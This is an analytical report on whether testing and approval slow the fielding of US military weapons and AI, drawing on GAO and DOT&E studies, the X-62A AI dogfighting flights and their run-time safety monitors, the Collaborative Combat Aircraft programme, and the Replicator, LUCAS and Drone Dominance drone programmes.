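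The 2011 edition covered 41 programmes and reached a similar conclusion. In June 2011, DOT&E director Michael Gilmore and Pentagon acquisition chief Ashton Carter signed a memo saying that only 7 of 40 delayed programmes had delays related to testing, according to Military Periscope (2011). Carter's job was to buy weapons, so he had less reason than Gilmore to defend the tests.

These figures count each programme once, whether it waited three weeks or a year for a range, so the study does not show that testing caused 23 percent of the total delay. It also leaves out programmes that stayed on schedule. Testing may have found just as many faults in those, in which case faults alone would not explain why the others ran late.

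Many of the delays also did not keep weapons from troops. The decision on full-rate production of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, slipped by more than seven years, but this left "aircraft deliveries unaffected", according to the study. The longest delay, 15 years or more, was for the PAC-3 version of the Patriot air-defence system. In operational tests in 2002, it fell short of some key requirements, so the Army put off full-rate production but kept buying missiles. The Army used Patriot in Iraq in 2003, where Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three allied airmen. It later changed the software to address problems found in both the tests and the war.

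DOT&E has an interest in what is found to cause delay. Inside Defense's *Key Issues USAF depot plan LSM design FLRAA program schedule* reported that the 2014 study could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence. DOT&E also decided which delays to blame on the test and which on the weapon, and the two can be hard to separate. COBRA, a mine-detecting sensor for the Fire Scout, ran more than four years late. One reason was that the Navy chose to add an operational assessment to get more evidence and reduce risk, and the assessment then slipped because the range was busy and no Fire Scout was available. Another was that COBRA could not get security approval because of a real weakness in the sensor, which used obsolete operating systems and lacked the disk space for upgrades.

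Other cases in the 2011 edition show how much depends on the way a test is run:

- MALD, a decoy missile, had to wait for the only Pentagon range with the right electronic-warfare equipment, and a shortage of qualified staff there held up the data by more than two months. But the tests exposed two failures that would otherwise have appeared on "the first day of combat".
- The Army tested its Gray Eagle drone during training that units needed anyway before deploying. This revealed reliability problems and added no time to the rapid fielding schedule.
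- Spider, a landmine system controlled by soldiers through a network, failed operational tests in 2007 and 2009, partly because its software was hard to use. The Army urgently fielded 66 systems in 2009, but by 2011 there were reports of almost no use.

Spider is some of the better evidence that fielding a flawed system early may not lead to troops using it. Commanders may have had other reasons to leave it in storage, but tests had already shown that soldiers struggled to operate it.

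### Views from outside the testing office

Complaints about DOT&E are much older than military AI. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the office was impeding acquisition reform through unnecessary oversight and excessive demands for detail in reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, opposed the changes the Pentagon then proposed, arguing that they addressed perceived rather than documented problems.

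GAO returned to the issue in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) and found few significant disputes over operational testing and limited increases in cost and schedule. When testing did contribute to higher costs, it was usually not the only or main cause, according to *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, an account of the audit by the advocacy group POGO. Programmes that overlapped testing with production had more serious trouble, because they sometimes had to refit weapons they had already built. GAO's finding carries more weight than DOT&E's own, since GAO does not run the tests or depend on them for its budget.

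The Mitchell Institute (2021), an airpower think tank, found a similar problem in aircraft programmes. The programmes tested too little before deciding to start production, so they missed faults that only a complete aircraft in realistic conditions could reveal. When those faults appeared, the programmes could not keep to their ambitious test schedules. A programme that plans no time for repairs will seem on schedule until its first serious test, which makes the test look like the cause of the delay.

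### Immature technology and the fast track

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, which together cost more than $2.4 trillion. The average major programme now expects to take just over 12 years from its start to its first usable capability. That average is probably too low, because it excludes six programmes that have yet to set a new date. The causes of delay that programmes reported included immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results. GAO did not calculate how much each contributed, but its only new recommendation concerned immature technology.

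That recommendation applies to the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route meant to produce a working prototype or fielded system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route started with immature technologies. GAO generally calls a technology mature once it reaches level 7 on a nine-level scale, which roughly means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programmes started with technologies at level 3 or 4. The Army did not identify the critical technologies of its XM30 infantry vehicle until seven years after putting it on the fast route, and several turned out to be immature.

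The middle tier is a rough test of whether lighter procedures produce weapons faster. By law its programmes do not count as major defence programmes, so the ban on full production before operational testing presumably does not apply to them. Yet GAO sees growing evidence that they are "not delivering fieldable capabilities faster". The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon often used the middle tier for its least mature ideas, which might have taken even longer by the ordinary route. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years, but it was also an updated version of an aircraft that had flown for decades.

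Problems with the product also delayed two recent programmes. DOT&E reported that the Navy changed the schedule of the MQ-25, an uncrewed carrier aircraft, in December 2022 because of production delays and poor quality control at suppliers. The Navy also postponed tests of a new radar-hunting missile, the AARGM-ER, while engineers fixed faults found in earlier tests. FlightGlobal reported that DOT&E expected operational testing to start only after the Navy had declared the missile ready for use.

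### Why a cost share is not a delay

RAND's cost shares for testing, 21 percent for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, do not measure how much testing delays a programme. A drone programme could spend $21 million of a $100 million budget on tests that run while the factory prepares for production, and lose no time. A four-month wait for a test range to become available might cost very little and still delay fielding by four months. The shares also do not show what a programme would have spent on repairs if it had tested less.

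Testing is sixth on Steckler's list of eight barriers to military AI, but the list is not a ranking. Steckler based it on interviews and personal experience as an Army aviation officer, and did not estimate how many months each barrier adds. Some of the other barriers would remain even if the Pentagon abolished testing. The best object-detection models that can run on a drone's own hardware perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Mass production would need alternatives to Chinese parts, and those alternatives do not yet exist. Steckler's example of institutional slowness is the Army's physical fitness test, which took twelve years to replace, about as long as it takes to deliver the average major weapon.

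Steckler thinks a major war would remove many of the political and bureaucratic barriers but could not immediately remove all the technical and industrial ones. He argues that testing and oversight should be "modernized, not eliminated", because soldiers' trust will determine how widely the military uses AI.

### Software that is already finished

Most of this evidence concerns aircraft, ships and missiles that take years to build. AI software can be ready to use on the day the Pentagon buys it, so approval is more likely to be the last thing delaying its use.

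GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, examined 13 federal purchases of AI, four of them by the Pentagon:

- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot
- Cyclops, which helps the crew of the XM30 find targets
- Project Linchpin, the Army's shared infrastructure for building and testing AI
- Maven, which picks out possible targets in imagery for people to assess

GAO grouped the difficulties that officials described into six areas: access to experts, rights to data, slow contracting, vague requirements, testing, and price. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they struggled to decide how to test AI, and the government's standards institute said well-defined universal tests did not yet exist. But GAO did not report that testing had delayed any of the four Pentagon systems. The clearest complaints about time concerned contracts and staff. Officials at the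 Department of Veterans Affairs said ordinary contracts could take two years to award, and a Homeland Security team said a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed its work. For the XM30, the obstacle was price. The Army rejected a proposal to license AI for about $300,000 per vehicle per year.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common any problem is. GAO also asked about difficulties in general and did not trace each system's schedule, so it could easily have missed a delay caused by testing.

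The best evidence that assurance slows AI concerns the security approval known as authority to operate. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy officer (Courtney, 2026), reports that this approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. Hegseth's January strategy set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models across the Pentagon within 30 days of their public release. Six months is about 4 percent of the 12 years a major weapon takes, but six times the period the strategy allows for a new model. The developer may release a better model before the approval arrives.

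Courtney's range appears to be a general estimate, and it does not separate the time reviewers spend examining software from the time the software waits in a queue. But some of the work is clearly repetitive. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would not even have to review the Air Force's evidence when assessing the model for ships' turbines. Army software approved for an office network needs another assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. Some retesting makes sense, because a ship's turbine differs from an aircraft engine and a battlefield network is easier to attack than an office one. But the services could save time by accepting the parts of each other's evidence that still apply, without removing any test that might find something new.

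## The X-62A test aircraft and uncrewed combat aircraft

A six-month approval is a bigger obstacle if engineers have to repeat it whenever they change the software. The US Air Force tried to avoid this problem with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that it uses to test flight controls. The Air Force limited what any AI pilot could make the aircraft do, so engineers could revise the AI between flights without showing again that the jet was safe to fly.

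### From simulation to dogfights

Many of the AI pilots came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its machine-learning agents learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Agents had already beaten human pilots in simulated combat, but those simulations had no rules to stop them from exceeding the F-16's structural limits, so some of the winning manoeuvres might have damaged a real aircraft. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that developers added such rules only shortly before live flights.

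An agent could fly the X-62A only after showing that it could routinely fly safely. The team tested whether agents stayed within the aircraft's flight limits, avoided collisions and followed combat training rules, such as firing only with a clear line of fire. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon as saying that this work came "in advance of formal verification methods". This means nobody could prove mathematically that an agent would always obey the rules, so the team had to rely on trials. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, says in *Autonomy for the World* that the team also had "knock-it-off" criteria, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

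The X-62A had two further protections in the air: a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, and safety pilots on board who could disengage the AI. The Air Current reports that the trip system first proved itself in the late 1990s and that the Air Force left it unchanged when it upgraded the jet for machine learning in 2022. Together, the trips and the pilots supplied independent control of the aircraft. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that high risk and a "lack of independent control" had historically kept machine learning out of such roles.

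The first AI flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme shared 12 flights, in which their agents fought simulated opponents. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' agents in minutes. They could also update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Retraining an agent can invalidate its earlier trials, but it did not affect the safety trips. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the upgraded X-62A had brought full-scale flight tests forward by at least a year. There was no similar programme without the safety trips against which to check his estimate.

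By September 2023 the ACE team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. (Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 flights came before the dogfights, while Kohler's Air Force account appears to include the dogfights in the total.) The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

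The Air Force has not said who won. Hefron told reporters that the result was classified and that the question missed what the team had mainly tested, whether the AI could fly safely enough for pilots to trust it. The record is encouraging but small. Even if one unchanged agent had made all 21 flights without a safety failure, testers could say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate was below about 13 percent per flight. But the software kept changing. The number of lines changed shows how quickly the engineers worked, but it does not measure whether the later agents were safer.

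ACE's combat demonstrations continued in 2024. The Air Force has since used the X-62A for other experiments, including flights in which Lockheed Martin's AI tried to evade missiles, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*.

### How a monitor overrides the AI

The X-62A's safety trips are an example of run-time assurance. A simple, verifiable monitor tracks a component too complex for engineers to verify, and a backup controller overrides that component if it is about to break a limit. Some F-16s already protect human pilots this way. When their software predicts a crash into the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls the jet up.

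In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe a newer version that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. One test set a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet. Suppose an AI agent is diving towards this floor at 20 degrees and 700 feet per second, and the backup is a 2 g pull-up (twice the force of gravity). Under a simplified model like the one in the paper, the jet would lose about 900 feet before levelling off. The monitor keeps calculating how low the jet would go if the pull-up began immediately.

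| Altitude in the dive | Lowest point if the pull-up began now | Margin above the floor | Backup's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 ft | 20,100 ft | 1,400 ft | Almost 0% |
| 20,000 ft | 19,100 ft | 400 ft | 2% |
| 19,700 ft | 18,800 ft | 100 ft | 37% |
| 19,600 ft | 18,700 ft | 0 ft | 100% |

A basic monitor would leave the agent in full control until 19,600 feet and then give the backup full control. Singletary and colleagues instead blend the agent's commands with the backup's. The backup's share is *e* to the power −*βm*, where *m* is the margin and *β* determines how sharply the backup takes over. The table uses an illustrative *β* of 0.01 per foot. If the agent commands about 0.9 g to hold its dive at 19,700 feet and the backup commands 2 g, the controls receive 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 2, or about 1.3 g, so the jet is already starting to pull out.

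If the jet starts with some margin and the backup has full control by the time that margin reaches zero, the jet can always recover above the floor, however badly the agent behaves. Engineers can therefore replace the agent without repeating the proof.

But the proof holds only if the model is accurate. The jet in the example is descending about 240 feet per second. If its controls took half a second longer to respond than the model assumes, it would fall another 120 feet and drop below the floor. Engineers can guard against this by adding a buffer, but the monitor then interferes earlier, when the agent may have a good reason to fly low.

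In the flight tests, a human pilot stood in for the AI and deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 scenarios over five flights. The jet stayed above the floor, although it bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. It also exceeded a separate g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls were more complicated than the model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes and call these violations minor, which seems fair for a limit of 4 g. However, Singletary runs a company that sells safety technology for robots. The tests also do not show how the system would handle an AI agent's commands.

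### What the monitor cannot check

A monitor can enforce only limits based on things the aircraft measures reliably, such as altitude. It could also block a missile launch outside a permitted zone. But a jet could stay within all 200 of the X-62A's limits and still shoot down an airliner. To check whether a target is an enemy, the monitor would have to identify it independently, and a system that could do this well would probably be as complex and hard to verify as the AI.

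The dogfights provide little evidence about such mistakes. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that X-62A testing does not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. An agent that flies well when it is given its opponent's position may do much worse when it has to find the opponent despite jamming and decoys. Testers would still need separate trials of target recognition.

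### From the X-62A to drones without pilots

In April 2024, the same month it announced the dogfights, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the YFQ-42A had mission software from Collins Aerospace and the YFQ-44A had mission software from Shield AI. Both used a government-owned design standard meant to let engineers move mission software from one aircraft to another.

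On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics had designed this autopilot for hard manoeuvres. The company's president said the autopilot had made only about 43 flights, compared with almost 700,000 for the company's standard one. Trimble reports in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the new autopilot also has to incorporate the limits that protect the aircraft from dangerous commands.

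This is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy the X-62A's approach. Its safety trips had been in use for more than two decades, and pilots were on board in case the trips failed. On the YFQ-42A, the layer meant to be dependable was new, and no pilot was on board to take over. Limits on the AI are only as trustworthy as the software that enforces them, so a new aircraft may need a lot of testing before its makers can change the AI quickly.

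The Air Force paused YFQ-42A flights for about six weeks, until 21 May, while General Atomics corrected the software and the technical authorities reviewed the changes. Ground tests continued, and an Air Force experimental unit carried on with an exercise using the second supplier's aircraft, the YFQ-44A, so the pause does not seem to have delayed the programme as a whole. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response supported its decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The crash was costly, but it exposed the fault before any squadron depended on the aircraft.

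On 17 June the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies, four months ahead of schedule. It plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and by September it was aiming for at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Tests have continued alongside production. In July a YFQ-44A fired a live missile at a digital target. In November Shield AI's software flew several CCAs in formation and in long-range air combat practice (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). A YFQ-42 launched a missile from its internal bay in a test reported on 2 December.

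### How the Air Force is approving the new aircraft

The Air Force is buying the aircraft and their mission software separately, and the aircraft are in production before the software is ready. Six companies can compete to supply the software, and three of them received money for a first six-month phase of development. The Air Force will choose a main supplier by summer 2027, when the software must be good enough for initial operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

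In principle, this separation could make approval faster. If the flight controls keep the aircraft within safe limits whatever the mission software commands, a software update might need only a short flight-safety check. But the common design standard mainly ensures that the parts fit together, not that a new combination is safe or effective in combat. The Air Force does not appear to have published a standard for certifying trained models in CCAs, or said how much testing each update will need. Its announcements do not make clear how much of the mission software consists of trained models.

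Weapons tests have proceeded in stages. The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could study its handling. They then checked in simulation that it carried out an operator's commands correctly before firing a live missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. If the operator also picks the target, the aircraft should be exempt from senior review. Because a human makes the hardest decision, the Air Force does not yet have to show that an AI can make it.

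Under an unusual term in the software contracts, the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets users' needs, judged partly on their feedback. A company could therefore lose money if its software passes its tests but goes unused, which gives it a reason to care about adoption as well as fielding. This incentive cannot replace tests for rare failures that users may not see until a war.

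### Faster experiments, but not yet faster fielding

The X-62A flights are good evidence that run-time assurance can speed up experiments. Engineers flew revised agents within hours, which would have been hard to justify if the jet's safety had depended on each agent. But development also includes training, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that training ACE's agents could take years. It also reports that the X-62A needs too much time and money to support plans for more than 1,000 CCAs.

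The experiments may also have helped start a weapons programme. DefenseScoop reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said ACE's success had contributed to his decision to go ahead with CCAs. Kendall later flew in the X-62A, on 2 May 2024, but the Air Force had already chosen the two companies by then. His statement supports the claim that test results can win the trust of senior officials, but it is weaker evidence that they can win the trust of the pilots who will have to rely on the aircraft.

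The CCA programme has moved quickly. It went from the choice of prototypes to production contracts in 26 months, and Anduril says no fighter has done this faster in more than half a century. If the aircraft and software are ready for operations in 2027, the programme will have taken little more than three years from the choice of prototypes, compared with an average of 12 years for major weapons. But the Air Force also had two competing suppliers, accepted more risk in testing and bought aircraft before the software was finished. Any of these could explain the speed without run-time assurance. GAO's July audit has no separate assessment of the programme that might help show which explanation is right.

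The software competition could provide better evidence by summer 2027. If the Air Force clears substantially retrained software for uncrewed flight within days because the limits around it have not changed, the X-62A's method will have shortened a step toward fielding. If each update requires months of new trials of the whole aircraft, the method will have saved time mainly in the laboratory and on the test range.

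## Replicator, LUCAS and Drone Dominance

Since 2023 the Pentagon has also tried to buy drones that are far cheaper than uncrewed jets, so that it can afford to lose them in large numbers. Three programmes for buying such drones have each treated testing differently. Replicator mainly bought an existing weapon whose early testing had been limited. The Pentagon sent LUCAS, a long-range attack drone, overseas while trials continued at home. Drone Dominance uses competitive trials to decide which drones to buy.

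### Why Replicator delivered hundreds

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator in August 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. At the deadline in August 2025, several current and former officials suggested that troops had received only hundreds, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified.

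*Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase until a few months before the deadline, still called it "mission accomplished". Officials told MeriTalk that the programme had put thousands more drones on contract. These orders don't count as fielded drones, but they suggest a reason for the shortfall. If thousands of drones were on order and only hundreds had arrived, many were probably waiting for factories to build them.

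Two officials who worked on Replicator gave Steckler the most detailed explanation, and they mainly blamed bureaucracy. Hoping to save time, Hicks had chosen not to seek a separate budget for Replicator, so the money came through the military services. The services then required the Replicator team to go through their existing contracting arrangements instead of faster ones. After the team selected the Switchblade attack drone, one office managed the aircraft and another managed its munition. This account is first-hand and plausible, but both officials are unnamed, and Steckler does not say how many months of delay each obstacle caused.

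A committee from the services picked the aircraft, and Steckler suspects that its officers lacked some of the necessary technical expertise. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, at roughly $100,000 each. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists $300 million that the Pentagon asked to move from other programmes and $200 million from Congress for fiscal 2024. Spending all of that on Switchblades would have bought 5,000, with nothing left for boats or software. Steckler contrasts the price with that of Ukrainian drones that cost less than $1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because a war in the Pacific would require much longer range than most of those drones have. Still, choosing an expensive weapon made it harder to buy thousands of drones.

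Reasonable evidence also suggests that industry was too weak. Steckler says the industry was partly to blame, and Senator Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in March 2026 that the American drone industry was "essentially starting from near zero" (Wicker's office, *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*). Neither gives production records for Replicator's suppliers.

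Software problems are a less convincing explanation for the delays. The Pentagon hired seven companies to work on autonomy and on controlling different drones together, and the Congressional Research Service says swarming would probably require further advances in AI or communications. Problems with that work could have delayed swarms, but would not explain why drones that soldiers can fly one at a time arrived late.

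Steckler does not report that either official blamed testing. When he discusses testing, he cites Replicator as an example of relatively quick fielding. The Congressional Research Service does not list testing among the causes either, although it questions whether the chosen systems have enough range and can cope with bad weather. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first systems met the needs of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, but it is classified in full. It might contain evidence of a delay caused by testing, but no public evidence points to one.

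### What limited testing did to the Switchblade

The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a drone that flies around until it has a target and then dives into it. The United States began sending Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, before Replicator existed. Russian forces there use jammers that can block the GPS signals a drone uses to navigate and cut its radio link to its operator. Steckler reports that the Switchblade underperformed and that limited initial testing had left it unprepared for such jamming.

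In the model of delay, the chance *d* that a test finds a flaw can differ between flaws. For example, flights without jamming may be very good at revealing a weak wing but almost useless for a weak radio link.

Steckler does not describe the trials or say how often the Switchblade missed, so it is hard to judge how much difference better tests would have made. Russian jamming also became more sophisticated during the war, and testers could not have anticipated all of it. The case is stronger evidence that limited testing can harm a weapon's performance than that it slows fielding, because the Pentagon later bought Switchblades for Replicator. AeroVironment, the manufacturer, may have fixed some of the problems by then.

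One answer to jamming is a drone that can finish its mission without an operator. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that people expected Replicator to "accelerate hard decisions" about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. Few of the scientists, industry experts and officials he covered disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Experts thought people would inevitably become supervisors if forces launched drones in swarms.

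Three years later, there is no public sign that Replicator forced such a decision. A Switchblade's operator normally chooses the target, so the Pentagon could buy hundreds of Switchblades without deciding whether to trust AI with that choice, and without senior review under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon may have made such decisions about other Replicator systems in secret.

### How LUCAS reached combat

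LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of miles and explodes on its target. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, makes it. Each drone costs about $35,000, according to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs $2 million or more, though it carries a much larger warhead.

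| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | The United States obtains a Shahed from Ukraine |
| May 2024 | The idea for an American version reaches a Pentagon policy office |
| July 2025 | Hegseth inspects LUCAS at the Pentagon |
| Summer 2025 | SpektreWorks wins a $30 million contract |
| 23 November 2025 | LUCAS drones are at a base in the Middle East |
| 3 December 2025 | The Army reports trials with inert payloads in Arizona |
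| 16 December 2025 | US forces launch a LUCAS from a Navy ship in the Gulf |
| 28 February 2026 | US forces use LUCAS in combat against Iran |

Steckler's figure of less than a year runs from the contract to combat, but development took longer. Michael Horowitz, who headed the policy office, told Altman (2026) in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon* that the office became involved in May 2024. That makes 21 months from proposal to combat, still very fast by Pentagon standards.

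LUCAS did undergo tests. The Indiana National Guard hosted trials called T-REX and says they helped take the drone from a public demonstration to operational use in seven months. The Army flew it at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where testers did not have to compete with crewed fighters for the runway or airspace. Before the launch at sea, staff assessed whether sailors could safely store, move and handle the drone on board, where they would be the people most exposed to a faulty weapon.

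The Yuma tests were at an early stage. Schauer (2025), in *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*, reported that nobody had yet built the warhead intended for LUCAS. Colonel Nicholas Law, who oversees experimentation at the Pentagon, said his team was "getting our baby steps in" before safety certification testing. Work on automated target recognition was also still to come. Yet LUCAS drones had been in the Middle East for at least ten days by then, and they went into combat less than three months later.

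Engineers may have finished the warhead and its safety tests in the intervening weeks, or Central Command may have used a different warhead and accepted some of the risk. Either way, sending drones overseas before the trials ended kept at least part of the testing from delaying their use. Crews could train and work out how to use LUCAS while engineers in Arizona continued looking for faults. A serious fault would have left the squadron with drones it could not safely arm, but at $35,000 each, the drones were cheap enough to justify the risk.

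### How LUCAS has performed

Officials have praised LUCAS but released no performance figures. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called it "indispensable" in the first week of the war. When a reporter asked what kinds of targets it had hit, he answered, "Good ones", according to Altman's *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As "Indispensable" By U.S. Admiral* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the drones "work very well so far". Central Command used them again in April but did not disclose how many it launched or what they struck, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says 'hundreds' of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026).

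There were fewer LUCAS drones than some of the praise implies. DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut* reports that Michael put the stock "in the dozens", though Cooper spoke of "countless" one-way attack drones. Even if 50 drones had flown without a malfunction, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 6 percent malfunction. A video reportedly shows a LUCAS that came down largely intact in Iraq, but one drone is little evidence of how often they fail.

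Horowitz describes LUCAS as accurate but "pretty easy to shoot down". It can still be useful, because commanders can fire many at once or use some to distract air defences from more valuable missiles. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each drone was for. Horowitz supported the programme but still says any weapon must be tested to prove that it works reliably.

LUCAS shows that the Pentagon can put a drone into combat while testing continues. But it is weak evidence that lighter testing caused the speed, because engineers started from a design that Iran and Russia had already used extensively. In the model's terms, this lowered *p*, the chance of a serious flaw. The drone was also simple, and Central Command wanted it urgently. Despite this speed, the Pentagon sent only dozens of LUCAS drones to war, fewer than the hundreds of drones that Replicator had delivered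 by its deadline.

The case provides even less evidence about testing AI. The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026) reports that software from the company Noda lets one person control several drones. But no official has said that LUCAS used a trained model to find targets over Iran. A drone that flies to coordinates a person has chosen needs much less assurance than one that must recognise a missile launcher by itself.

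The Army's plans could require that harder kind of testing. It wants units in the Pacific and Europe to launch such drones at targets including enemy warships (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*). A ship may have moved many miles by the time a slow drone arrives, so either an operator or the drone's software has to find it again. If that job falls to the software, success against fixed targets in Iran will be poor evidence that the software works.

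The government owns the LUCAS design, so it can hire several manufacturers, and in November 2026 a company called Machina won a $9 million contract to prove that robots can build the drone at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). Testing the design cannot show that each factory follows it correctly. Inspectors would have to check samples from every site, or a badly made batch could reach units even though the design had passed its tests.

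### A trial that is also a purchase

Drone Dominance, a programme that Hegseth began in 2025, buys small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. In their Senate testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) say the programme has $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months and intends to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. West was the Pentagon's senior adviser for the programme, and Metz was its manager.

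The Drone Dominance programme tests drones before choosing suppliers, whereas officials in an ordinary programme choose a supplier mainly from written proposals and test the product later. Drone Dominance has four phases, each with its own competition. For the first, the Pentagon invited 25 companies to Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, from 18 February 2026. Military operators were to fly and evaluate the drones in mission tests, and by early March the Pentagon was to order 30,000 drones from about a dozen winners for roughly $150 million, or $5,000 each.

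Steckler said the criteria included ease of use and speed of production. The Shrike 10 Fiber, from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter, won with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. West and Metz do not explain in their testimony how judges would weight the criteria, so readers cannot infer a hit rate from the score. A drone could gain points because its maker can deliver quickly, which matters to a buyer but is not evidence that the drone works.

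The Shrike won while avoiding the problems that make autonomy hard to test. It trails a thin optical fibre that carries video and commands, so radio jamming cannot cut its link to the pilot. Because the pilot can guide it all the way to the target, testers don't have to prove that a trained model can recognise a tank.

The competition saves time because the Pentagon has to choose a supplier anyway, and using the trial to choose one adds little delay. The Pentagon also learns early whether ordinary operators can use the product. For Replicator, by contrast, a committee chose the Switchblade despite its trouble in Ukraine.

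However, ranking drones does not show that they are reliable. The best of 25 could still be poor, and an event lasting a few weeks leaves little time to find rare faults. Twenty missions without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That may be good enough for a $5,000 drone, but not for software that decides whom to attack. Companies will also bring carefully prepared drones, and the thousands they build afterwards may be worse.

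The programme's managers also have a conflict of interest. They need to buy many drones quickly, and they run the competition that decides whether drones are good enough to buy. West and Metz's testimony mentions military operators as judges but no role for DOT&E, the independent testing office. The operators have good reason to be strict, because soldiers like them will use the drones, but they did not design the competition.

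The purchases are spread over several phases, and the first order is for about 15 percent of the planned drones, which limits the damage from a bad choice. Winning companies work with frontline testing units and are supposed to improve their drones every week or month. This is closer to continuous testing than to a single pass-or-fail test, and it can reveal faults that the competition missed.

Under the February plan, organisers would make later phases harder by using more counter-drone measures, so companies would have to cope with blocked communications and navigation. This should reduce the risk of repeating what happened with the Switchblade. West and Metz also expected drones to need features that reduce operators' mental load. The number of winners would fall to three to five by the last phase, while orders would grow and prices would drop. Metz told senators that the goal was less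 than $2,000 per drone, according to The Washington Times (2026).

If companies add AI to meet these demands, testers will need more flights in more varied conditions, and the competition may no longer fit into a few weeks.

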